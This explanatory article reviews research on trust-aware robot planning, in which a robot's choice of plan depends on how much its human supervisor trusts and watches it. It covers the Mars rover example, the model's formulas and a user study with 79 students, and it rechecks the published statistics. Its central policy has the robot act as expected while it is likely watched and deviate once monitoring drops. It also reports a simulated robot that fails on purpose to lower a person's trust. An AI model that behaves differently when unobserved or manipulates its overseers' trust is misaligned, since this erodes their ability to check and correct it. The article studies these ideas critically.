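# Sarath Sreedharan and colleagues on trust-aware planning in repeated human-robot interaction

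## A robot, a supervisor and two different pictures of the task

In trust-aware planning, a robot chooses its actions partly according to how much a person trusts it. Between 2021 and 2023, Zahra Zahedi, Mudit Verma, Sarath Sreedharan and Subbarao Kambhampati, all computer scientists at Arizona State University when the work began, developed a version for a common arrangement in which a robot carries out a series of tasks. A human supervisor is responsible for the result and, during each task, may watch the robot, stop it, or leave it alone and do something else.

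A supervisor who watches every step of every task gains little from having a robot, because watching takes time. Watching can also do harm, since a supervisor who sees the robot do something baffling will tend to stop it, even if it was on its way to finishing the job by a better route. The robot can prevent this by always doing what the supervisor expects, but then it may waste effort on every task. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the robot behave as expected while trust is low, and move to the efficient behaviour once trust is high enough that the supervisor seldom looks.

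That last step may make a reader uneasy, because a robot that behaves one way when observed and another way when alone seems to be what supervisors worry about. Whether such a robot has earned its supervisor's trust or is exploiting it depends on what the two behaviours are, who is right about the task, and what the supervisor thought the robot was doing.

### Planning with one model and with two

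In automated planning, a robot works from a formal description of its task, called a model. The model lists the facts that can hold in the world, such as "the rover is at waypoint 3" or "the store is empty". A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. The model also lists the robot's actions, each with preconditions (facts that must hold before the robot can take the action), effects (facts the action makes true or false) and a cost. Finally, the model includes an initial state and a goal.

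A plan, written π, is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. Its cost in a model M, written C(π, M), is the sum of the costs of its actions, or infinite if an action's precondition fails in that model or the last action leaves the goal unmet. The optimal plan is the one with the lowest cost. Cost depends on the model as well as the plan, so the same sequence of actions can have a low cost in one model and be impossible in another.

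Human-aware planning starts from that observation and describes a task with two models. Mᴿ is the robot's own model, and Mₕ is the human's belief about what the robot can and will do. The two may differ over anything, including the actions, the goal and the current state of the world. The supervisor forms an expectation from Mₕ, while the robot's optimal plan comes from Mᴿ. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019) point out in *A unifying framework for expectation-aware AI planning* that a system that makes the best decisions in its own model can therefore still "appear to be inexplicable to the observer".

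Zahedi and her co-authors add two strong assumptions. They assume the robot's model is correct, so the human is wrong wherever the two models disagree. They also assume the robot has access to the human's model, which in practice means someone has found out what the supervisor believes.

### The rover and the Martian

Their worked example is a rover on Mars. The problem comes from the 2011 International Planning Competition. Tathagata Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati adapted it in an earlier paper, giving the rover a human supervisor, an astronaut they call the Martian. The trust paper uses that version and adds metal to the soil and rock that the rover can collect.

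The rover has a new feature. It can carry soil, rock and metal at the same time, and has no need to empty its store before it takes another sample. The Martian is unaware of this. In formal terms, the Martian's model gives each of the three sampling actions an extra precondition, namely that the store is empty. (The Martian has a second false belief, about what the rover must transmit before it can take a photograph, but it plays no part in the first task.)

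That first task is to transmit metal data from two places, waypoint 0 and waypoint 3. Zahedi (2023), in *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction*, a doctoral dissertation, lists both plans:

| Explicable plan | Optimal plan |
|---|---|
| 1. Sample metal at waypoint 3 | 1. Sample metal at waypoint 3 |
| 2. Transmit the waypoint 3 data from waypoint 3 | 2. Transmit the waypoint 3 data from waypoint 3 |
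| 3. Drive to waypoint 0 | 3. Drive to waypoint 0 |
| 4. Drop the contents of the store | |
| 5. Sample metal at waypoint 0 | 4. Sample metal at waypoint 0 |
| 6. Drive back to waypoint 3 | 5. Drive back to waypoint 3 |
| 7. Transmit the waypoint 0 data from waypoint 3 | 6. Transmit the waypoint 0 data from waypoint 3 |

Every action has a cost of one, so the explicable plan has a total cost of seven and the optimal plan six. The extra action is the drop, which is harmless but unnecessary in the rover's model and essential in the Martian's. In the Martian's model, the optimal plan fails at its fourth action, where the rover tries to take a second sample with a full store. A Martian watching this plan would see the robot attempting something impossible and would have good reason to stop it.

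### Measuring surprise, and two ways to reduce it

The explicability score turns this into a number. Write πᴱ for the plan that the human expects and δ for a distance between two plans. Then

EX(π) = −δ(πᴱ, π).

A score of zero means the plan perfectly matches the expected one, and the score becomes more negative the further the plan strays from it. Researchers can choose δ in different ways. A common choice is the difference in cost between the robot's plan and the plan the human expected, with both costs measured in the human's model.

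By that measure, the rover's seven-action plan scores 7 − 7 = 0. The six-action plan has infinite cost in the Martian's model, so it scores minus infinity. A score can also be negative but finite. On one map that the team later used in experiments with people, the robot's preferred route is possible in the human's model of the building but costs 19 units there, against 13 for the expected route, so it scores 13 − 19 = −6.

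The score measures agreement with the human's expectation, which may be a poor one. The Martian's expectation is out of date. Zahedi also points out that an explicable plan need not raise trust, because the human may expect the robot to be bad at its job. A supervisor who predicts a clumsy plan and then sees it has no new reason for confidence in the robot.

A robot can raise its score by changing its behaviour or by changing the human's model. To change its behaviour, it searches the plans it can execute for the one nearest to what the human expects, which for the rover means adding the useless drop. It can instead keep the plan without the drop and give the human an explanation, ε, which is a set of statements about the task. Once the human accepts these statements, the human's model becomes Mₕ + ε, and the robot's plan is compared with what the human would expect in the corrected model.

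In planning research, a minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of statements that makes the robot's plan optimal in the human's eyes. For the first rover task, the rover only has to explain that sampling metal does not require an empty store. With that correction, the Martian would also arrive at a six-action plan, and the score of the optimal plan rises from minus infinity to zero. The rover doesn't need to correct the Martian's mistakes about soil, rock and photographs, because this task does not involve them. A robot may also give a partial explanation, which makes its plan look better to the human but not optimal.

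Sreedharan and colleagues add the cost of explaining to the cost of the plan. One simple way to set this cost is to count the statements in the explanation. The rover's explanation then costs one unit and its actions cost six, for a total of seven, the same as the plan with the useless drop. A real supervisor would presumably remember the correction, so one statement would save a drop on many later trips. The formal model leaves out this saving because it carries over only the supervisor's level of trust from one task to the next.

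The human may also reject the explanation. Zahedi notes that a supervisor with little trust in a robot may hear its explanations as excuses or as further evidence that the robot is confused. If so, a robot may need some trust before it can use explanation to build more. The later version of the work still treats the two methods as interchangeable. A plan counts as explicable if it matches the human's expectation, whether from the start or only after an explanation, and the robot chooses the most efficient plan that qualifies. The team left it to future research to determine whether people respond to the two methods in the same way.

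### Where the work comes from

Before working on trust, Sreedharan co-authored the 2017 papers on explicable planning and on explanation as a repair to the human's model. The trust papers build on both and belong to a wider programme that he and Kambhampati call human-aware AI.

Sreedharan (2023) summarised the research programme on a single page in *Human-Aware AI*, a talk in the New Faculty Highlights programme of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference. He compared the trouble between AI systems and their users to the "double empathy problem", a psychological theory that traces autistic people's social difficulties partly to differences in communication and thinking between autistic and non-autistic people. On this view, the trouble comes from the mismatch between the two parties, and an AI system may be more unlike its user than any other human is. In his account, a main source of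 confusion is the gap between what a person expects of a system and what it does. To close that gap, the system has to allow for differences between itself and its user in knowledge, powers of inference and vocabulary. He planned to work next on problems including value alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what people actually want.

The rover example involves only the first of the three differences, since the Martian merely lacks a fact. The Martian plans as well as the rover does and has a word for everything in the rover's model. Real supervisors will probably also differ from their robots in planning ability or vocabulary.

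Zahedi's research focused on trust. In 2019 she, Sailik Sengupta and Kambhampati had studied a single encounter between a supervisor and a robot with no shared history, and had asked how much the supervisor must watch the robot to keep it to a safe plan. The 2021 preprint covered repeated encounters, and Zahedi and her co-authors said it differed from earlier research in two ways. Other groups had used estimates of trust to steer a robot's individual actions, while the preprint used them to choose a whole plan for each task. It also considered the trust that comes from behaviour people can understand, which earlier work had paid little attention to.

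In *Modeling the Interplay between Human Trust and Monitoring*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2022) used a web-based experiment to estimate how likely people are to watch a robot at a given level of trust, a quantity that the planning model needs. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) followed in January 2023 with a more general theory. It was written with Erin Chiou, a researcher in human systems engineering at Arizona State. By then Sreedharan had moved to Colorado State University. The planning paper appeared in its final form at the 2023 conference on human-robot interaction, and Zahedi's dissertation brought the papers together that December. Zahedi is the first author of all of them. Kambhampati supervised the doctorate, and Zahedi calls Sreedharan a mentor in the acknowledgements.

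The collaborators have since pursued separate lines of research. In *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making*, Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan (2024) reviewed research labelled "human-aware" and found the term popular but still poorly understood. In *A Game-Theoretic Model of Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2025) returned to the question of when a supervisor should watch.

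### What it means to trust the rover

The rover can satisfy a watching Martian by changing its plan or explaining it. If the Martian is busy elsewhere, the rover can skip the drop without doing either. Trust matters here because it affects whether the Martian watches.

The planning paper takes its definition of trust from a 1998 article on organisations by Denise Rousseau and colleagues. They define trust as a state of mind in which a person intends to accept vulnerability because of positive expectations about what another party intends or will do. The supervisor is vulnerable because they are responsible for the task. Zahedi and colleagues say the supervisor can accept that vulnerability in two ways: by not watching while the robot might be doing something inexplicable, or by seeing it do something unexpected and letting it continue.

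A supervisor who lets a strange plan continue has seen the evidence and decided that the robot may understand the task better than they do, whereas one who looks away has not judged the plan and may well assume that the robot is doing the ordinary thing. Sreedharan and colleagues expect supervisors to watch the robot less often, and to stop it less often, as their trust rises.

This definition is convenient for a planner because it ties trust to what a supervisor does, which a robot needs to predict when choosing a plan. But it doesn't require the supervisor's positive expectations to be true. The January 2023 framework starts from a different definition, by John Lee and Katrina See, who describe trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In that framework, trust is appropriate when it matches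 the robot's real chance of doing what the person expects. Under Rousseau's 1998 definition, a Martian who goes off to other work, confident that the rover will empty its store between samples, fully trusts the rover. This holds even though the rover will collect the metal data using a plan that the Martian would probably have stopped.

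## How the model chooses between expected and efficient behaviour

Before each task, the rover must choose a plan without knowing whether the Martian supervising it will watch. It knows how much the Martian trusts it, and can estimate from that how likely the Martian is to watch. Zahedi and colleagues therefore have the rover plan on two levels. On the lower level, an ordinary planner produces candidate plans for each task. On the upper level, the rover picks one of them, taking into account how the choice will affect the Martian's trust and therefore later tasks.

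### Three candidate plans

In the 2023 version of the paper, the robot has three candidates: the explicable plan, the optimal plan (which comes without an explanation) and a balanced plan. The balanced plan gives up some explicability to save some cost, for instance by minimising a weighted sum of the two, and may come with a partial explanation. If Cₑ is the cost of carrying out a plan, explanation included, then

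Cₑ(explicable) ≥ Cₑ(balanced) ≥ Cₑ(optimal), and

EX(explicable) ≥ EX(balanced) ≥ EX(optimal).

The authors left the balanced plan out of their demonstrations and compared only the two extremes.

The upper level is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The states are trust levels, the action is the choice of plan, and each step is one task. Each trust level has its own fixed task, so the model can represent a supervisor who gives the robot different work as trust grows. The robot knows these tasks in advance and can compute all its plans beforehand.

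### What each choice costs

The expected cost of choosing plan π at trust level i is

C(i, π) = (1 − ω(i)) · Cₑ(π) + ω(i) · C_w(i, π),

where ω(i) is the monitoring probability, the chance that a supervisor at that level watches, and C_w is the cost when they do. Watching makes no difference to the cost of an explicable plan. With any other plan, the authors expect a watching supervisor to stop the robot at some point. C_w then consists of the steps the robot has already taken plus a penalty for not reaching the goal.

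In the rover's first task, the explicable plan costs seven and the optimal plan six. Suppose a watching Martian stops the optimal plan at its fourth action, after the rover has incurred a cost of three, and that an unfinished task carries a penalty of six (a figure invented for this example). If the Martian watches with probability 0.721, the optimal plan costs 0.279 × 6 + 0.721 × 9 = 8.16 on average, so the rover should follow the explicable plan, which includes a useless drop. If the probability is 0.233, the average is 0.767 × 6 + 0.233 × 9 = 6.70, so the rover should follow the optimal plan. With a penalty of eight, the explicable plan is better even at the lower probability, because the optimal plan saves only one action.

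The formula has no separate term for the supervisor's time, although saving that time is much of the reason for wanting trust. In the formula, high trust is useful because it makes the supervisor less likely to interrupt an efficient plan.

The robot also has to weigh present costs against future ones. It does so with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a cost n tasks away by γⁿ. At γ = 0.5, a cost three tasks ahead counts for an eighth of its size. The best policy picks, at each trust level, the plan that achieves the minimum in

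V(i) = min over π of [C(i, π) + γ · Σⱼ P(j | i, π) · V(j)],

where V(i) is the expected discounted cost from level i onwards and P(j | i, π) is the chance that trust moves to level j. With γ near zero, the robot considers only the task in hand, and behaves explicably only when the risk of an interruption makes that cheaper. With γ near one, it will also pay extra now to reach a level where later tasks cost less.

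### How trust moves

The transition rules are short:

- An explicable plan raises trust by one level, or keeps it at the top.
- Any other plan raises trust by one level with probability 1 − ω(i), leaves it unchanged with probability ω(i) · P(EX), and lowers it by one level with probability ω(i) · (1 − P(EX)). At the top level, the first two probabilities together give the chance of staying there.

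P(EX) ranges from 0 to 1 and grows with the plan's explicability score. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest an exponential function, under which a watching supervisor would often forgive a small surprise but almost never a large one. In their demonstrations, they simplify P(EX) to 1 for the explicable plan and 0 for the optimal plan, so every optimal plan the supervisor sees lowers trust by one level.

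The term 1 − ω(i) is the probability that nobody watches, and it doesn't depend on the plan. An unwatched success raises trust however the robot achieved it. Sreedharan and colleagues reason that a supervisor who returns to a finished task without having checked on it will think better of the robot. They assume that the robot is right about the task, so an unwatched plan always succeeds.

Explicable behaviour is therefore a precaution that helps only if the Martian happens to look. When the Martian is elsewhere, the plans with and without the drop raise trust by exactly the same amount, so the rover wastes an action by including it.

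### The rules over many rounds

The calculation below, which is not a result from the paper, applies these rules from the model to a long series of tasks. It uses the monitoring probabilities the team estimated from participants' choices in its experiment, sets P(EX) to 0 for the optimal plan, and assumes the robot switches to optimal plans at level 3.

| Trust level | Plan | Chance that the supervisor watches | Next level | Long-run share of rounds |
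|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explicable | 0.721 | 2 | 0% |
| 2 | Explicable | 0.638 | 3 | 15% |
| 3 | Optimal | 0.523 | 4 if unwatched, 2 if watched | 28% |
| 4 | Optimal | 0.233 | 4 if unwatched, 3 if watched | 57% |

Level 1 drops out because the explicable plan at level 2 always moves trust up, so the supervisor never falls back to the bottom. For the other levels, write s₂, s₃ and s₄ for the long-run shares. In the long run, moves up between two neighbouring levels must be as frequent as moves down:

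- Between levels 2 and 3: s₂ = 0.523 · s₃.
- Between levels 3 and 4: 0.477 · s₃ = 0.233 · s₄, so s₄ = 2.047 · s₃.

The shares add up to one, so s₃ = 1 / (0.523 + 1 + 2.047) = 0.280. That gives s₂ = 0.146 and s₄ = 0.573. The supervisor sees a surprising plan in 28% of all rounds (0.523 × 0.280 + 0.233 × 0.573 = 0.280).

The trust-aware robot leaves more than a quarter of its tasks unfinished because the cost function assumes that the supervisor stops any inexplicable plan they see. The supervisor watches about 37% of rounds and sees such a plan in three-quarters of those. A robot that always behaves explicably leaves fewer tasks unfinished. It reaches trust level 4 after at most three tasks and stays there, and its supervisor watches only 23% of rounds and never sees an inexplicable plan. The trust-aware robot's advantage is that it can use the more efficient plan, which it attempts in 85%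 of rounds and completes in 57%.

Those figures would improve if the robot kept to explicable plans until level 4 instead of switching at level 3. It would complete the efficient plan in 62% of rounds, and the supervisor would see a surprise in only 19%. If every task had the same costs and an interruption cost more than an explicable plan, waiting until level 4 would also cost less in the long run. Switching at level 3 can therefore be better only if tasks differ in cost, future costs are discounted, or the penalty for being stopped is small.

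### Does an unwatched success raise trust?

The long-run figures depend heavily on the rule about unwatched success, and later experiments give some idea of how realistic that rule is. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) asked people to count medicines in a simulated hospital while robots made deliveries. In each of 60 trials, participants either sent a robot off by itself or steered it by remote control. When they sent it off, they carried on counting and learned only whether the delivery had succeeded. The researchers treated trust as a hidden state, either high or low, and estimated it from the choices of 16 people. They found that after a success, high trust always stayed high, as the rule implies, but low trust became high with a probability of only 0.21.

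The two models aren't exactly comparable. A move from low to high in a two-level model may be worth more than one step in a four-level model, the delivery robots failed a quarter of the time, and each trial introduced a robot with a new name. But the results depend heavily on the rule that an unwatched optimal plan always raises trust. If it did so with probability 0.21 and the rest of the calculation stayed the same, the supervisor would spend 22% of rounds at level 4 instead of 57%, and would see a surprising plan in 32% of rounds.

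The difficulty of the task probably matters too. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) had people supervise a simulated robot that picked objects off grocery shelves. They estimated from 33 participants that a success on an easy pick never turned low trust into high trust, while a success on a pick among obstacles did so with probability 0.64 (a rough estimate, with a standard error of 0.27). The supervisors were watching, so the result doesn't directly test the unwatched case, but it suggests that a robot can't build trust on easy jobs alone. The trust-aware model doesn't account for difficulty.

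### The rover's policy and the parameter tests

For four sample tasks on Mars, the planner chose the explicable plan at the first three trust levels and the optimal plan at the fourth. Starting from the lowest trust level, this policy has an expected value of −179.34, compared with −415.89 for a rover that always follows the explicable plan. These values are the negative of the discounted cost, so the trust-aware rover's expected cost is 57% lower.

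Both rovers behave identically until they reach level 4, so the whole gap comes from what happens after that, mainly from how much lower the optimal plan's cost is for a single task. In the 2021 preprint, Zahedi and colleagues gave the Martian monitoring probabilities of 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The 2023 paper has 1, 0.74, 0.49 and 0.24, but both versions report the same two values. The trust-aware policy should have a higher cost if the Martian monitors about a quarter of the top-level tasks than if the Martian never monitors them, so at least one set of probabilities is probably not the set used to produce the results.

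Sreedharan and colleagues also tested how much the policy depends on the settings, using the office maps from their experiment with people. They tried monitoring probabilities that stayed the same at every trust level and others that fell at different rates as the level changed. They also varied the discount factor from 0.001 to 1 under three patterns of monitoring, tried three sets of trust values, and shuffled the tasks into ten random orders. They call the policy very robust because most settings led to the same one, with explicable behaviour at levels 1 and 2 and optimal behaviour at levels 3 and 4.

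The model's choice of behaviour is robust to changes in the numbers, but the tests did not vary the transition rules, including the one for when the robot succeeds unwatched. Shortcuts also reduce the robot's costs far more in the office tasks than in the rover's first task. In the most extreme office task, the explicable plan has a cost of 500 units and the optimal plan has a cost of 19.

### A supervisor who learns nothing but trust

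The two levels can be separated because the tasks are independent and only trust carries over between them. In the long-run calculation, the supervisor sees a surprising plan in 28 of every hundred rounds but never revises their beliefs about what the robot can do. A real supervisor might work out after a few rounds that the robot's map is better than theirs. They would then expect the optimal plan, and the robot would no longer have to choose between expected and efficient behaviour. Or they might decide that the robot is erratic and start expecting something else, so that previously explicable plans would no longer be explicable.

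*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) treats the human's belief as something that changes over time. It presents a controller for a robot car that has to merge repeatedly in front of the same human driver. The controller continually estimates two hidden quantities: the driver's momentary strategy, meaning how they weigh progress against safety, and their slower-changing belief about whether the robot car is assertive or defensive. A driver who comes to believe that the car always gives way will stop letting it in. Earlier controllers prevented this by making the car unpredictable, which damaged trust. BAIT gives explicit weight to both influence over the driver and trust. In a user study, it merged about as well as the unpredictable controllers, and people trusted it significantly more. Predictability can be a disadvantage for the car but not for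 the rover, because the driver, unlike the Martian, is competing with the robot for space.

Zahedi and her co-authors assume that the robot knows the supervisor's habits as well as their beliefs. In their model, the probability of monitoring depends only on trust, and the robot knows when a supervisor at each trust level would stop each plan. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) gave supervisors a target-tracking task to do while they supervised the robot. Their fitted model suggests that people interrupt the robot more on difficult jobs when both their trust and their engagement are low. Two supervisors with equal trust may therefore behave quite differently, and a robot that plans from trust alone would misjudge at least one of them.

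### When the robot cannot read trust

The trust-aware policy also requires the robot to know the supervisor's current trust level. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the supervisor could report it or that the robot could ask questions. That is workable between short rounds of a game but tiresome in a job that lasts months. Errors are also serious. If the robot mistakes a level 1 supervisor for a level 4 one, it runs a surprising plan with a 72% chance of being watched when it expected 23%.

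Alternatively, the robot can infer trust from the person's behaviour using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the robot can't see part of the state. It keeps a probability for each possible value of the hidden part and updates these as evidence comes in. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues used this approach before the rover model existed, in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020), which extends their 2018 paper. In their task, a robot cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table, and a person could step in and take any object the robot reached for. The robot moved the low-risk bottles first and left the glass until it estimated that trust was high. A comparison robot that ignored trust reached for the glass first. Participants took over the glass less often with the trust-aware robot, by 31% in an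 online experiment with 201 people and by 71% in a test with a real robot and 20 people.

Chen and colleagues also considered a robot that was likely to drop the glass. In simulation, the robot's best policy with an overly trusting partner was to fail on purpose with the bottles, so that the person would step in and save the glass. The rover would never do this, because its model assumes that the rover is right and so includes no benefit to lowering trust. Trust was not a strong predictor of behaviour in this study, though, as a model of human choices that included trust fitted the data only slightly better than one without it (log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40).

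Mangalindan and colleagues applied the same approach to their shelf-picking robot, which could attempt a pick alone or ask the supervisor to do it. Under the best policy, the robot never asks on easy picks and attempts difficult ones alone only if it estimates the probability of high trust at above about 0.73. In a second experiment, 18 people worked with this robot and with one that ignored trust. Their median score was 84 with the first and 69 with the second. The robot's trust estimates, which were based only on behaviour, also rose and fell with participants' survey ratings of their trust. However, no participant chose any of the three lowest ratings, so the match is untested where trust is very low.

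A robot working beside a person can use other signals. Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, tracked people's movements while a robot arm helped them pour chemicals. Their best classifier used these movements and the arm's own motion to predict, with 84% accuracy, which of two robot movements a person would prefer as more trustworthy. That preference doesn't give the level of trust, however, which a policy that switches at level 3 needs. The cameras also can't track a supervisor who has left to do other work. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) argues more broadly that trust has several facets and shifts with context even when nothing has gone wrong, so a robot should keep measuring proxies for it as it works.

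Zahedi and her co-authors name a POMDP version as the natural next step. The table-clearing, shelf-picking and delivery models can't serve as that version without changes, because in all three, trust responds mainly to whether the robot succeeds, fails or asks for help. None of them represents a supervisor who loses confidence because the robot's plan looks wrong, even though the robot is about to succeed.

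## What people did over ten rounds with the robot

In the model, a supervisor watches the robot less as trust rises, and loses trust after seeing a surprising plan. To find out how real supervisors behave, Zahedi and colleagues recruited 79 computing and engineering students at Arizona State University and put each in charge of a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, the robot had one task in an office building, and the student chose between watching it and labelling pictures for extra points.

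### The game

A student earned 100 points if the robot reached its goal and lost 200 if it failed. The student could earn another 100 by labelling pictures, whatever the robot did, but then could not intervene. A student who watched instead saw the plan one step at a time and could stop the robot, for a total score of 50 that round.

These payoffs favour labelling unless the robot is quite unreliable. If it fails with probability q, a student who labels earns 200 − 300q points on average. One who watches earns at most 100 − 50q, and only by stopping exactly those plans that would have failed. Labelling therefore pays better whenever q is below 0.4. If the robot was always right about the task, as the planning model assumes, the best strategy was never to watch at all. Watching was cheap, though. The instructions offered $10 plus one cent for every ten points, up to $2, so a student who watched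 a successful round instead of labelling gave up ten cents. (In the paper itself, the bonus appears as one cent per point.)

The students' map of the building differed from the robot's. The instructions told them to expect the robot to take the shortest route. They also warned that the robot might believe something about the building that the student didn't, and that this belief was "not necessarily true". A student who saw the robot attempt something impossible according to the student's map had good reason to stop it.

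After each round, students learned whether the robot had succeeded. They then rated from 0 to 10 how predictable it was, how much they could count on it, how much faith they had that it would cope with similar situations, and how much they trusted it overall. The average rating, divided by ten, gave a trust score between 0 and 1. This scale was divided into four equal trust levels, and the level determined the robot's next task.

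| Trust level and task | Cost the student expects | Explicable plan, real cost | Optimal plan, real cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reach a red point | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 2. Bring coffee to a room | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| 3. Bring coffee to a room, on another map | 11 | 17 | 8 |
| 4. Take coffee from room 1 to room 2 | 13 | 500 | 19 |

Ordinary steps cost one unit each, but clearing or crossing rubble costs between 4 and 245, so a route that looks like 13 steps to the student can cost the robot 500.

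Each student worked with one of four robots. The trust-aware robot took the explicable plan at levels 1 and 2 and the optimal plan at levels 3 and 4. Of the other three, one always took the explicable plan, one always took the optimal plan, and one chose between them at random.

### One task accounts for the saving

Zahedi and colleagues measured team performance by adding the cost of the robot's plans to the minutes the student spent watching, about three for each watched round. Over ten rounds, this total cost averaged 155.97 for the trust-aware robot and 3,170.20 for the always-explicable robot.

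Almost all of that gap comes from task 4. (The team did not report this or the other checks below, which are arithmetic on the published numbers.) The two robots behave identically on tasks 1 and 2. The trust-aware robot saves nine units on task 3 and 481 on task 4. Ten watched rounds of any other task would add up to at most 200 units, so a mean of 3,170 implies that students with the always-explicable robot spent about six rounds in ten on task 4. They reached task 4 by trusting the robot, so the design heavily penalized this robot for earning trust, which it was good at. Watching adds at most 30 units to any total, so the result also provides very little evidence about the supervisor's time.

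The size of the gap also depends on the experiment allowing no explanations. If each statement cost one unit and the supervisor accepted the corrections, even ten corrections to the student's map would reduce the cost of task 4 to 29. Without explanations, the always-explicable robot had to incur a cost of 500 units to avoid a surprise that a few sentences might have removed.

Zahedi and colleagues report that the trust-aware robot also had a significantly lower cost than the random one. They don't claim that it had a lower cost than the always-optimal robot, which by construction has the lowest-cost plan for every task. If the trust-aware robot is better than the always-optimal one, it must be because people trust it more.

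One of the published cost figures must be wrong. The standard deviation for the always-explicable robot is given as 4,044.63, but ten rounds with that robot can only cost between 80 and 5,030, so with a mean of 3,170 the standard deviation can't exceed about 2,500. The reported means and deviations also give a t statistic of about 3.2, not the reported 9.63. A standard deviation one third as large, about 1,348, would give exactly 9.63, so the deviation is probably the misprint. The cost difference is statistically significant either way.

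### The students who dropped out of the analysis

Zahedi and colleagues excluded everyone who had watched three rounds or fewer, reasoning that these students had not seen enough of the robot to judge it. They do not state how many remained, but their published values of t and the effect size d imply that 52 of the 79 did. When a test compares the same people before and after, d (the average change in standard deviations) equals t divided by the square root of the number of people.

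| Robot | Recruited | Kept (implied) | Mean trust after round 10 | Change in trust from round 1 to round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-aware | 24 | 18 | 0.74 | d = 0.84, p = 0.002 |
| Always explicable | 18 | 10 | plotted only | d = 1.59, p = 0.001 |
| Random | 20 | 11 | 0.546 | d = −0.05, p = 0.88 |
| Always optimal | 17 | 13 | 0.385 | d = −0.05, p = 0.85 |

The rule removed a quarter of the students with the trust-aware robot and 44% of those with the always-explicable one. This is a problem because the robot's behaviour affects how much people watch it. The rule would remove a student who quickly came to trust a predictable robot and turned to the pictures, even though the model predicts that trusting supervisors will do this and the payoffs favour it. It probably removed some of the most trusting supervisors of the always-explicable robot, though a few students may simply have preferred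 labelling from the start.

The team appears to have recruited the 17 people in the always-optimal group later, because the 2021 preprint reported the other three groups with the same numbers of students (24, 18 and 20). If so, whether a student got this robot or one of the others was not random.

### How much trust each robot won

By the tenth round, students trusted the trust-aware robot far more than other students trusted the always-optimal one (0.74 versus 0.385, one-tailed p = 0.0008), and the difference was similar when averaged over the last two or three rounds. The evidence that students trusted the trust-aware robot more than the random one is weaker. Zahedi and colleagues report p = 0.032 from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.064, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

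They also compared how much trust changed between the first round and the last. It rose more with the trust-aware robot than with the random one (p = 0.039), but the difference from the always-optimal robot was not significant (p = 0.096). In a footnote, they suggest outliers may be the reason and report p = 0.043 with one of them removed, but a result that depends on dropping one student after seeing the data is weak evidence. A better argument for the trust-aware robot is that students first rated their trust after round 1, when some had already watched the always-optimal robot do something baffling. Any trust they lost in that round is missing from the measured change, so the test may understate the difference.

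The comparison with the always-explicable robot matters most because the trust-aware robot is supposed to build trust more efficiently. Trust rose with both robots, and the difference between the increases was not significant (p = 0.149). Zahedi and colleagues write that this "seems to imply" there is no significant difference in how well the two build trust, and conclude that their approach can be much more efficient than constant explicable behaviour.

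A non-significant difference between groups of 18 and 10 is weak evidence that the groups are the same. The test statistic implies that trust rose about 0.6 standard deviations more with the always-explicable robot, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 1.4. The data fit anything from a slight advantage for the trust-aware robot to a very large one for the always-explicable robot. Showing that two groups are similar takes an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference lies within limits fixed beforehand. Zahedi ran one for a different study in the dissertation, but not for this one.

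Zahedi and colleagues expected trust in the trust-aware robot to catch up with trust in the always-explicable robot over a longer series of tasks. Their own transition rules suggest it would not. In the long-run calculation, the trust-aware robot's supervisor is at the top trust level in 57% of rounds, while the always-explicable robot's supervisor never leaves it.

### Do people who trust the robot watch it less?

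In their 2022 paper, Zahedi and colleagues estimated the monitoring probabilities from 558 observations of 62 people. The 2023 planning paper gives a second set of estimates.

| Trust level | Trust score | Chance of watching, 2022 | Chance of watching, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.673 | 0.721 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.628 | 0.638 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.565 | 0.523 |
| 4 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.282 | 0.233 |

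The two sets agree, but they are hardly independent evidence, because they very probably come from the same sample. The 62 people are as many as in the trust-aware, always-explicable and random groups together, and the proportions of undergraduates and graduates are the same as in the 2021 preprint. Zahedi also says in the dissertation that the monitoring study was part of a bigger experiment. For the 2023 estimates, the team left out the students who had the trust-aware robot, to avoid biasing the numbers towards its own model.

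In the 2022 estimates, the chance that a supervisor watches the robot drops by only 11 percentage points between trust levels 1 and 3, then halves above level 3. The robot in the experiment switched to surprising plans at level 3, when more than half of its supervisors were still watching.

Trust also predicts individual choices rather poorly. The correlation between trust and watching is about −0.2, so differences in trust account for about 4% of the variation in whether people watched. To test the model, Zahedi held back 12% of the data, or about 67 choices if she drew them from the 558. The four-level model gave these choices a log-likelihood of −43.4 (closer to zero is better), compared with −46.4 for a coin toss. A model that treats trust as continuous did slightly worse than the four-level one, at −44.6.

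The reported significance of the correlation (p < 0.0001) needs correcting. Zahedi reports 1,114 degrees of freedom, but a correlation over 558 observations has 556. Counting each observation twice would give 1,114. The correlation would still be highly significant with the right number. A more serious problem is that each student supplied nine observations, which are not independent because a cautious student will tend to choose cautiously each time. If each student's nine choices carried only as much information as one, the p-value would be about 0.12. The true strength of the evidence lies between that case and the one where all 558 observations are independent.

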